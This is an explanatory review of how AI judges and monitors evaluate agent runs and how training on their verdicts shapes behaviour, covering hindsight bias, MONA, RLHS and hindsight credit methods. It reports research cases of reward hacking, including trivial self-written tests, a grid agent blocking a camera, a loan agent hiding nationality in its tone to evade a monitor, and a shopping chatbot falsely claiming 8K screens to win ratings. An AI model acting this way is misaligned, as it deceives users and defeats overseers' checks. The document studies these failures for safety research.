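Testing a judge that does give verdicts requires a similar comparison. A common method is to insert faults into correct runs and measure recall, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags. High recall looks like skill, but a judge that flags everything has perfect recall. *trajectory-judge* corrects for this by pairing each faulty run with the clean run it was made from:

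paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

The test set contains 100 clean runs of a customer-support agent and 300 copies with one inserted fault each. In 200 of the faulty copies, the agent's final reply is identical to the one in the clean original. For example, the agent may issue a refund without checking eligibility and then write the same message to the customer.

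A judge that sees only the request and the reply cannot tell these 200 runs from their originals. One such judge, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, had recall between 34% and 76% on the four types of fault involved, but its paired discrimination was zero on all four. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean full-price refunds and 10 of the 16 clean runs where the order had already been refunded, but none of the 50 other clean runs in which the agent passed the customer to a person. Its recall was therefore higher for faults that occur in refunds than for faults spread over every kind of case. With newer software for running the model, the same prompt gave recall of 20–26%, again with no discrimination.

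Pairing each faulty run with its clean original also matters for measuring whether a judge responds to outcomes. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or another wrong result, and 45% of those that did not. The 84% overstates how well it recognises harmful mistakes, because 55 of its 105 flags on harmful faults were on runs with the same reply as the clean original, which it would also have flagged. After pairing, discrimination was 0.39 for harmful faults and 0.05 for harmless ones, and all of it came from the two fault types that changed the reply.

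Seeing the steps doesn't guarantee discrimination either. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that saw each run in full flagged 397 of the 400, so its recall was 99% but its paired discrimination was about zero.

### What the judge is asked to check

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. This judge differed from the reply-only judge in both what it saw and what it was told to do, so a follow-up varied the two separately. On the 200 faults, telling the judge to check each step did not help if it saw only the reply. When it saw every step, paired discrimination was 1.00 if it was told to check each step and 0.69 if it was told to judge the reply.

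The loss came from two types of fault. When asked only about the reply, the judge caught just 32 of 50 calls that looked up an invented product code, and 6 of 50 that fetched the order again instead of the refund policy. It still caught all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount. A judge can therefore overlook a faulty step it can see because its instructions direct it to the result. Asking "was the customer's request handled well?" is not a reliable way to check the process.

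The step-checking judge also missed most invented promises in the final reply. The researcher added one to the reply in each of 50 runs, and the judge flagged only 18 percentage points more of these runs than of their originals. It caught one of the four invented sentences, an apology with a voucher, every time it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply included a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge checked all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and passed the run.

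These results come from two small, older models in one simulated support desk, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about current judges. But the zero for unchanged replies applies on average to any judge, however capable, that has only the request and the reply.

### Withholding the outcome or asking the judge to ignore it

An overseer worried about outcome bias can tell the judge to disregard the result or can withhold it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, draw the same distinction for discrimination and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Neither bias involves judging a decision by its result, so their work supports withholding outcomes only by analogy.

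Jhang's experiment gives more direct support. Its foresight estimates come from sessions that never contained the outcome. Instructing the model to ignore the outcome gave estimates that differed from these by a few points, in a direction that few people would have predicted. A person who has learned the result can't unlearn it, but with a language model, an overseer can easily send the prefix to a fresh copy of the judge.

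An overseer sometimes needs both the hindsight view and the prospective view. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) separates them when evaluating medical decisions. It uses later evidence in a separate check for invented facts and for reliance on results that weren't yet available. This check doesn't score clinical quality. Each piece of evidence has a random four-character code, so a decision that cites the code of a test result not yet released proves that the system used hindsight.

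Hiding the outcome can fail if the rest of the text was written by someone who knew it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, found this problem in tests of medical agents. Benchmark builders usually take the patient's story from a hospital summary that a doctor wrote after the diagnosis. The researchers gave four models different versions of the same 1,053 emergency cases and asked them to choose the correct diagnosis from 50 categories.

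| Text the model read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the arrival record and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary written in the style of a benchmark | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Deleting all names of diagnoses lowered the scores by a few points in every version but left the gaps unchanged. The remaining text contained revealing details, such as "melena" (black stools), a sign of bleeding in the gut. The patient may have mentioned this on arrival, or the doctor may have included it because the diagnosis made it relevant. The data contain no notes taken at the bedside on arrival that would show which happened, so the gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

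This is a reason to cut a reasoning trace at the step under review. A summary of the first half of a run does not count as a prefix if someone wrote it after the run ended, because the writer may have kept the details that turned out to matter.

### Outcomes the model already knows

A judge that sees only a true prefix may still know the outcome from its training. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tests for this with monthly summaries of US economic data from 2005 onwards. A model reads one month's data and proposes hypotheses about whether the market will rise or fall. Jia keeps the data the same but shows the date, removes it or replaces it with a false one.

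The main measure is how much more often the model predicts a fall in 11 crisis months, such as those of late 2008, than in 36 calm ones. If the model used only the economic data, adding the date shouldn't change this gap. Adding the date significantly widened the gap in all six 2026 models that Jia tested, and these models also became more pessimistic when Jia attached a crisis date to another period's data. Four of five 2025 models showed these effects, compared with none of the three 2024 open models on which Jia could measure the effect of the date. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the effects appeared in a 2026 model that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time but not in a 2024 model with 70 billion.

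A date in the prompt can therefore lead a model to use knowledge that the prompt doesn't contain. A general association between 2008 and falling markets would have the same effect as memory of the exact result. Telling the model to forget this knowledge doesn't seem to work well. Jia cites a study in which models instructed to ignore everything after a certain date still performed very differently from models that lacked the knowledge.

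Such memory can also hide other leaks. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) examines systems that look up evidence before deciding whether a claim is true. Including evidence published after the claim inflated their scores by 6.3 points. At most 3.1 of those points came from hindsight, and the rest came from having more evidence. This leak became visible only after the researchers removed a shortcut based on the model's memory. So if a test finds no difference between models that were given the outcome and models that weren't, the outcome may already have been in the memory of both.

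A judge that sees only the first three steps of a solution to a famous competition problem may still have memorised the published answer, and may favour steps that lead towards it. Using new problems, or private ones that have never appeared online, avoids this.

### Little direct evidence on mathematical steps

No model in the experiments above was asked to score a step in a mathematical solution. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), an early catalogue of biases in model judges, includes a related failure called fallacy oversight, in which a judge overlooks a logical error in the reasoning behind an answer. But the models it tested are now several generations old.

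In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, the closest evidence on current models, monitors were more likely to withdraw a correct alarm after learning that the final answer was right. The study included only 24 such solutions, and the monitors judged each one as a whole. The other results don't settle whether the same would happen with single steps. The strongest models in Nakayashiki's test ignored a chance failure completely, but they had a log that made the right choice obvious. The answer may influence the verdict more when a model judges a subtle step in a proof.

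A direct test would show the judge the same step with a note that the final answer was right, with a note that it was wrong, and with no note. Each false step would need a corrected version, as in *trajectory-judge*. Suppose a judge flags 60% of false steps and 20% of their corrected versions without a note, but 40% and 0% with a note saying the answer was right. The judge has become more lenient, but it separates false steps from valid ones as well as before, and a lower threshold for flagging might recover the false steps it now misses. If the figures fell to 30% and 15% instead, the note would have made the judge worse at telling false steps from valid ones.

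## What training on each kind of judgment produces

Most of the judges described so far only measured reasoning, so each mistake produced one wrong verdict. Mistakes do more damage when developers use the verdicts as rewards, because training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, including work the judge should have rejected.

Suppose a solver makes false steps of 20 equally common kinds, and a judge recognises 19 of them. The judge catches 95% of false steps when it is used only to measure them. Using its verdicts as a reward discourages the 19 kinds it recognises but not the other one, so after enough training the judge misses nearly all the remaining false steps. If those steps also help the solver reach a rewarded answer, they will become more common than before training. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did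 not intend.

A reward based on a forecast encourages the model to take steps that look promising to the forecaster. Judging steps in hindsight, by their results, instead encourages it to produce whatever the developer's measure of results counts as good, so the model can exploit flaws in that measure rather than in the forecast.

### Approving actions before their results are known

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for rewarding forecasts in a 2014 essay, available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He worried that if AI systems as smart as people pursue their own objectives, those objectives may shape the future as much as human ones do. He proposed instead an agent that takes whichever action its overseer would approve of most. He expected this agent to keep most of the benefits of a goal-directed one while being easier to define and more robust to errors. An overseer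 who scored outcomes directly would, in principle, have to evaluate the entire future following each action.

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, made a related case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. One part of it, *The spectrum* (2022), compares ways to build an AI that advises a business. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns on trades, product launches and hiring decisions. A process-based adviser learns to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly, with AI tools, before the results are known. A mixed design also imitates decisions that people chose in advance, but uses an opaque predictor of long-term results to pick between options that look equally good.

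Ought gave two reasons to prefer supervising the process. It can be used where nobody has access to outcomes, as in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. In the longer term, it helps avoid catastrophes caused by systems that game the measure of success.

The obvious objection is that overseers can approve only what they understand. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or reject it and risk "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

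### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the blog post *Thoughts on process based supervision* treats it as a newer label for what Ought and others had proposed. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

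reward for this action + expected rewards for all later actions

MONA changes the second term:

reward for this action + overseer's forecast of how much it will help later

The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action led to. Later actions still earn their own rewards, but those rewards don't affect the training of earlier actions.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacks, which need at least two steps that would not earn the reward separately. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simple causal model, that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to make the current step look good to the overseer, so MONA can't stop a chatbot from flattering its user in a single reply.

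Scoring each step, as a PRM does, doesn't give the same protection by itself. If training also credits each step with later rewards, the model learns steps that score well with the judge and lead to high rewards later.

Farquhar and colleagues showed this in three environments, using the same rewards for ordinary training and for MONA. In a coding task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. For example, if all ten tests for a function that checks whether a triangle is isosceles expect the answer "True", a program could pass by always returning "True". On average over ten training runs of each method, the agent trained with MONA earned a lower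 measured reward but wrote better code, according to tests that neither agent had seen.

In a small grid world, an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. It received one point per box, and the episode ended when a camera saw a box go in. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. An agent that optimised one step at a time, using an accurate forecast of each move's value, pushed in only one box, as intended.

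The remaining environment, a loan task, is described below. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game to see whether agents would collude, but agents never settled into collusion under ordinary training, so the game couldn't show whether MONA prevents it. They designed all these environments so that hacking would be rewarded, and the two successful ones that use language models have only two steps. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often it would matter in ordinary training.

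### The loan task

In the loan task, the agent reads an invented application and must rewrite it without the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application based only on the rewrite. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality there. In the records Farquhar and colleagues constructed, the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time, so an agent could earn more by breaking the rule.

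With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh and the rewarded decision was to accept, the agent presented her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent warned that she had very little disposable income.

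To confirm that nationality drove the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed it across the applications and kept everything else the same, including the rewarded decision. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score barely changed and was about as high as an agent could reach without using nationality.

The monitor seems to have had little effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its reward, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still left it out. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the monitor's penalty taught the agent to evade it.

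### When rollouts replace the forecast

Farquhar and colleagues then kept the one-step training but stopped using the overseer's judgment to score the rewrite. Instead, they gave the rewrite to a frozen model that made the loan decision, and they rewarded the rewrite according to the result. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to that tone, so its decisions again depended on nationality.

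This reward is essentially a rollout label, which many PRMs learn from. Such a label can measure usefulness accurately and still reinforce the wrong behavior. Suppose the frozen model makes the rewarded decision 70% of the time after a neutral rewrite, and a telling tone corrects half of the remaining errors. The success rate rises to 85%, so the rollouts correctly show that the tone helps. An overseer asked whether the rewrite is accurate and leaves out nationality would see no reason to reward the tone.

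One-step training removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its later self, but not its incentive to influence the frozen model. A follow-up with ordinary training and a frozen decision-maker showed that these incentives are separate problems. Early in training, the agent found a hack that needed little coordination between the two steps, and later it found a better one that did need coordination. One-step training should block the second kind of hack, but it can't block the first if the reward for the rewrite depends on the decision.

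Even a forecast made without rollouts can reward a hack if it predicts the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market that forecasts the agent's final reward. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding why the forecast was high. The researchers expect the best source of approval will often be the overseer's own prediction of how useful an action is, made without seeing what the agent does next. This ties the reward to reasons the overseer can understand.

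### Noisy forecasts and the price of foresight

The forecasts in the two language-model tasks were crude, but MONA still produced useful agents. The scores for test cases did not account for coverage, and the loan monitor checked only for nationality. Farquhar and colleagues ran a more controlled test in the grid world. They started with accurate forecasts, calculated from a policy that performed the task as intended, and added increasing amounts of random noise.

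The one-step agent performed the task more consistently when the forecasts were better. With noisier forecasts, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do well, which also made it more likely to discover the camera trick. Even with a lot of noise, some number of steps gave good performance without the trick. But the researchers could find that number because they knew what the trick looked like, and a developer using MONA to guard against unknown hacks would not know what to look for.

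In theory, MONA's performance depends on the forecast it uses. If the forecast equals the value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it can choose the best first action instead of copying the expert's. In this case, MONA is not guaranteed to do as well as a policy that ordinary training could discover.

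Scoring steps in advance could discourage good ones that the overseer doesn't recognize. An overseer who did this would probably have discouraged "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which looked like a blunder to top players until the game was over. Training on results was safe there because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is most valuable when the measure of results is unreliable and people can't judge the agent's steps well enough to catch every hack. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

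### Letting evaluators see the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite change. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation. If the conversation's value depends on what happens afterwards, the rating is a forecast based on the rater's current beliefs. The chatbot has just influenced those beliefs, so training rewards it for making people too optimistic.

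Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they give a rating. A "world model", which can be another language model, predicts what follows from the user's decision. It can do this without the conversation as input, so that if it makes mistakes, the chatbot can't increase its reward by telling the user something false.

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a shopping assistant. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, which sometimes left a feature unspecified, and the customer had to ask the chatbot about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the customer, the evaluator and the world model, and compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In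 the main version, the evaluator received only limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement.

The researchers also calculated a true utility, which was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, trained by reinforcement learning, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

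| When the evaluator gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback left customers almost completely satisfied but much worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said that none of them had it. In the last row, outcomes simulated by a much smaller model gave almost the same improvement, which supports the claim that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate.

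### The user study

Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B, on 200 people recruited online. Across ten shopping scenarios, they randomly assigned half the participants to each chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. All participants rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

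| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the strongest evidence for their argument. Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, although one gave much worse advice. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility, so collecting more of them would not have revealed the problem.

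But the participants only evaluated the chatbots. The training feedback came from a model playing a customer, so the study doesn't show how much real customers' ratings would have distorted the training. Participants who bought nothing received no new information, so if a chatbot had wrongly told them that no product met their requirement, their second rating could not reflect the good purchase they had missed.

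Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight feedback approaches an ideal evaluation as evaluators see further ahead. If each later step counts for 90% as much as the one before, and rewards range from 0 to 1, the consequences left out after 20 steps can shift a comparison by at most about 1.1 points. After 50 steps, the limit is below 0.05. This bound covers only consequences beyond the end of the simulation. It doesn't limit the effect of errors within the simulation or rule out the model influencing the outcomes that evaluators see.

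### Why the results differ

Training on judgments made after seeing the consequences brought back cheating in the loan task but reduced deception in the shop. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

| Task and reward | What the reward depends on | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, ordinary training | The monitor and the later decision | To hide nationality in the rewrite |
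| Loans, MONA with overseer's approval | The monitor alone, for the rewrite | To leave nationality out |
| Loans, MONA with rollouts | A frozen model's decision | To hide nationality in the tone |
| Shop, immediate rating | What the customer expects | To make false claims |
| Shop, rating after simulation | Whether the purchase met the need | To be more truthful |

One difference is who made the forecast. The customer knew almost nothing about the products except what the chatbot said, while the overseer in MONA's coding task could read the tests and check them against the problem. A prospective judge who could see the shop's product table would have caught the false 8K claim at once. Liang and colleagues compared hindsight only with an evaluator without that access, so their results show the danger of relying on a forecaster who depends on the model for information, not a weakness in all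 forecasts.

The outcome in the shop mostly revealed what Baron and Hershey call Actor Information, a fact that was already true during the conversation and that the chatbot could see. Luck mattered little, except where the product table did not specify a feature. If a chatbot openly described a purchase as a reasonable gamble and the gamble failed, an evaluator who had seen the result might mark the advice down even though it was sound.

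The model's influence over the consequences also differed. A chatbot can affect which television a customer buys, but not the resolution of its screen. In the loan task, the agent could influence the consequence because it was a decision by a model that had read the agent's words. Hindsight feedback in the shop could have the same weakness if the simulated outcome were a customer's happiness a week later. The chatbot could then get better feedback by persuading customers that resolution doesn't matter.

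The effect of showing an evaluator more results also depended on how success was measured. In the shop, success meant meeting the customer's requirement at a low price, which is close to what the designers wanted, so seeing more results helps the evaluator. In the loan case, decisions that followed nationality scored well against the records, although the designers had forbidden them, so seeing more results carries the same fault into the evaluator's judgments of earlier steps.

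Finally, the two methods address different kinds of hack. A false claim about a television fits in one reply, so the incentive to make it would remain even if credit couldn't cross steps. Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS targets a single-step problem, but they prefer to keep foresight feedback and improve the overseer in other ways because they think hindsight would be riskier with much more capable models. Their rollout experiment supports that concern when the model can influence the result, but it doesn't show that hindsight is harmful otherwise.

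The most useful missing experiment is to train the shop chatbot with MONA. If the customer's immediate rating served as the approval, the chatbot would probably make the same false claims as it does under ordinary feedback. If the approval came from an overseer who could read the product table, training might produce a truthful chatbot without any simulation.

### Hindsight credit for an agent's actions

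Much of the research on training agents aims to use the final result more precisely, which is the opposite of what MONA does. In GRPO, a common training method, a model attempts each task several times. Every action in an attempt receives the same credit, based on how the attempt's reward compares with the rest of the group. HCAPO, the method that Tan and colleagues built on the hindsight ratio, adds separate credit for each action:

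1. After an attempt, it adds the successful outcome to the model's input and measures how probable each recorded action now seems.
2. It divides that figure by the average for all actions in the attempt, and limits very large and very small values.
3. It multiplies the attempt's final reward by the result, compares the product with those from other attempts, and adds this to the GRPO credit.

In successful attempts, HCAPO ignores negative corrections, so it can increase the credit GRPO gave an action but can't reduce it. In failed attempts with a final reward of zero, the multiplication gives zero for every action, so the method can't identify the good steps.

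Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO appears twice because Zhu and colleagues reported their own GRPO results with GraphHCA, a later method.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Training time spent on hindsight credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, in the HCAPO comparison | 77.6% | 66.1% | None |
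| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% | 8.3% |
| GRPO, in the GraphHCA comparison | 73.4% | 75.4% | None |
| GraphHCA | 96.9% | 82.4% | 0.062% |

HCAPO's gain on ALFWorld is large against either GRPO baseline. On WebShop, it scores 7.7 points above the GRPO baseline in its own comparison but below the later one, so the evidence that it improves WebShop scores is weak. Its agents did finish WebShop tasks in fewer steps, about 5.8 instead of 7.8. The method requires little extra computation because the model only scores actions it has already written.

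In theory, HCAPO's hindsight ratio compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the result, but *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) points out that HCAPO never measures the probability without it. Suppose an attempt has two actions. One is obvious and has a probability of 0.95 either way, so its ratio should be 1. The other rises from 0.3 to 0.6 once the model knows the result, so its ratio should be 2. HCAPO instead divides 0.95 and 0.6 by their average, which gives the obvious action a ratio of 1.23 and the other 0.77, so the obvious action gets more credit.

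RELACE measures both probabilities. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 96.35% on ALFWorld and 79.43% on WebShop, against 87.0% and 68.5% for HCAPO. It also compares actions taken from matching states, so the correction may account for only part of the gain. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as measuring an action's relevance to the result, not its causal contribution. This limit is sensible because a model's judgment of which actions fit a success can reflect what successful attempts usually look like.

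### Using other attempts instead of a second opinion

GraphHCA assigns credit without asking a model to look back. It combines eight attempts at the same task into a graph, merging identical states, then estimates the chance of success from each state using how often the attempts took each path and how they ended. An action's credit is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success after it to the chance before it. If attempts succeed 40% of the time from one page of a shop and 80% of the time from the page a click leads to, the ratio is 2 and the click earns positive credit.

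This works as a hindsight ratio only if each action always leads to the same next state and the chance of success depends on that state, not on how the agent reached it. Under those conditions, GraphHCA can also credit a good step in a failed attempt, because other attempts may have succeeded from the same state. It clearly beat the best other graph-based method on ALFWorld (96.9% to 94.1%), but barely did so on WebShop (82.4% to 82.0%).

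Attempts that search the web or write long arguments rarely pass through identical states, so *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) creates comparisons by returning to earlier points in an attempt. After each turn of a question-answering agent, it measures the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. If a turn lowers this probability, the method may go back to before that turn, sample alternatives and continue one to the end, favouring those that raise the probability. It then gives the favoured alternatives less weight when calculating credit, because they are chosen more often than the agent would normally produce them.

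With an 8-billion-parameter model, TreeHCA answered 50.25% of questions that required several documents, compared with 48.62% for the best competing method. It took 11% longer to train than AT²PO, a similar method that explores where the model is uncertain. In a single-run comparison on a smaller model, exploration guided by hindsight scored 51.76%, compared with 51.17% when guided by uncertainty and 49.02% at random, so uncertainty gave most of the gain over random exploration. When Mukherjee and colleagues used AT²PO's credit rule instead of their own, exploring by hindsight did worse than exploring by uncertainty.

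All these methods were tested on the same kind of success they rewarded in training, so the results can't reveal reward hacking. More precise credit could make reward hacking worse. In the earlier loan example, a neutral rewrite succeeded 70% of the time and a telling tone 85%. If the agent used each equally often, it would succeed 77.5% of the time overall, and the hindsight ratios would be 0.90 for the neutral rewrite and 1.10 for the telling tone. An exact method would correctly identify the tone as the step that helped, and training would reinforce it.

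## Judging while there is still time to act

A review at the end of a run can find a mistake but not prevent its consequences. Often the only consequence is wasted computation. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people labeled every step taken by agents operating a desktop computer. The agents took an average of 6.2 steps on each subgoal they completed and 18.8 on each attempted subgoal that turned out to be impossible, for example because a menu lacked the option they needed.

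Errors also spread to later steps. In one of these tasks, the agent has to enter revenue and expenses in a spreadsheet, draw a chart from them, summarise them in a report and put the chart in a presentation. A wrong figure in the spreadsheet would reappear in all the later documents.

The most serious losses come from actions that nobody can undo. If an agent has sent money to the wrong account or deleted the only copy of a file, a reviewer who reads the log afterwards can only prevent the next such mistake.

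### Checking now or reviewing later

A simple model shows when an early check is worth its cost. Let b be the share of actions of some kind that are bad, and H the extra harm if a reviewer finds a bad action at the end of the run instead of before it takes effect. A judge that checks each action first catches a share s of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. Each false alarm costs C and each check costs J. The expected costs per action are

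review at the end: b × H

check before the action: b × (1 − s) × H + (1 − b) × f × C + J

The three terms in the second line are the harm from missed errors, the cost of false alarms and the cost of running the judge. The early check is cheaper if the harm it avoids exceeds what it costs:

b × s × H > (1 − b) × f × C + J

Suppose an agent issues 1,000 refunds, of which 10 are wrong and lose $200 each. A judge catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, and each false alarm takes $4 of an employee's time. The judge prevents $1,600 in losses and misses $400. The false alarms cost about $79, and the judge costs $20 at 2 cents a check. Now suppose the agent opens 1,000 web pages, of which 10 are bad choices that each waste 50 cents of computation. The same judge would prevent $4 of waste and cost $99, including the false alarms.

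H covers only what a later review can't recover, so it would fall to $100 if the company could get back half of each wrong refund. J can also be larger than it looks, because a judge that checks every step has to reread the earlier ones each time. Runs in OSWorld-Pro average about 55 steps. If the steps were equal in length, the judge would read 28 times as much text over a 55-step run as it would in a single review at the end, unless the system can reuse text it has already processed.

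### How false alarms add up

A judge that rarely flags good steps by mistake can still interrupt many good runs. If it wrongly flags 2% of good steps, independently of one another, it interrupts 33% of faultless 20-step runs (1 − 0.98²⁰) and 67% of faultless 55-step runs. To interrupt no more than 5% of faultless 20-step runs, it could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of good steps.

Checking fewer steps is usually easier than building a judge that accurate. If only 3 of the 20 steps are risky enough to check, the original judge interrupts about 6% of runs without errors. False alarms may also cluster in a few confusing runs. The judge would then interrupt fewer runs, but some of them repeatedly.

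### Interruptions that break good runs

The harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. If it sends a refund to an employee for review, the employee can approve it in a minute. But many systems instead send the agent a warning or make it try again, which can derail a run that was going well.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small model to predict failure from an agent's steps. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or left the action in place and added a warning. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it gave a failing example a higher risk than a successful one 94% of the time (guessing gives 50%). Yet on questions that required several documents, every version of the intervention lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1,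 from 64.0% to 38.5% or less. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost between 0 and 4 percentage points.

Let p be the share of tasks an agent fails without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a 50-task pilot on simulated household tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. Across all 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Intervention helped here mainly because the agent had so few successes to lose.

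Some of the apparent recoveries and disruptions may be luck, since an agent can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time without any intervention. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing such actions at equal numbers of attempts. Otherwise, a retry triggered by an alarm can look effective just because it gave the agent another chance.

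### Hard tasks and failing runs

A high AUROC can also come from recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run only by its task's observed failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task it is no better than guessing, because every run of that task gets the same score.

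Knowing that a task is hard can help a developer decide whether to attempt it, but not whether to stop a particular run. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task by the same agent, monitors' early predictions had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. In their simulations with a fixed computation budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Predictions improved later in the run, when less computation was left to save.

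FailFast–RestartSmart, a system whose training included successful and failed runs of the same task, reportedly cut token use by 14.6–20.4% while wrongly flagging 5% of successful runs.

These results concern predictions of failure, which depend on everything the agent might still do. Checking whether an action breaks a rule is easier. If the agent is about to pay a refund without checking eligibility, a judge can detect this from the prefix, whether or not the run would have passed its final test.

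### Flags raised from the prefix

The judges in *Counsel* saw only the prefix and had to judge whether each step contained an error and explain why. The agents handled customer-support requests or analysed data with code. Three experienced data scientists then labelled the judges' 1,131 flags.

| Judge | Flags | Right step and reason | Right step, poor reason | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
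| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

More reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B much more precise. According to the paper, its strongest judge reached about 88% agreement on the location of errors and 65% on the explanation, slightly more than any judge achieved over all its flags. The labels seem fairly reliable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 on 15 runs that all three people labelled.

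The last column is a share of flags, while the false-alarm rate f from the cost comparison is a share of good steps, so a judge that flags few steps can have a low f even if many of its flags are wrong. The annotators looked only at flagged steps, so the dataset doesn't show how many errors no judge flagged. GPT-OSS-120B at high effort correctly located 362 errors and Qwen3 located 216 in the same runs, so Qwen3 caught at most 60% of the errors. Qwen3 made fewer false accusations partly because it flagged fewer steps.

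The annotators, unlike the judges, saw the whole run. This probably helped them understand what each step did, but it may also have led them to reject reasonable warnings because the agent later recovered. Measuring how often this happened would require some annotators to label the same flags from the prefix alone.

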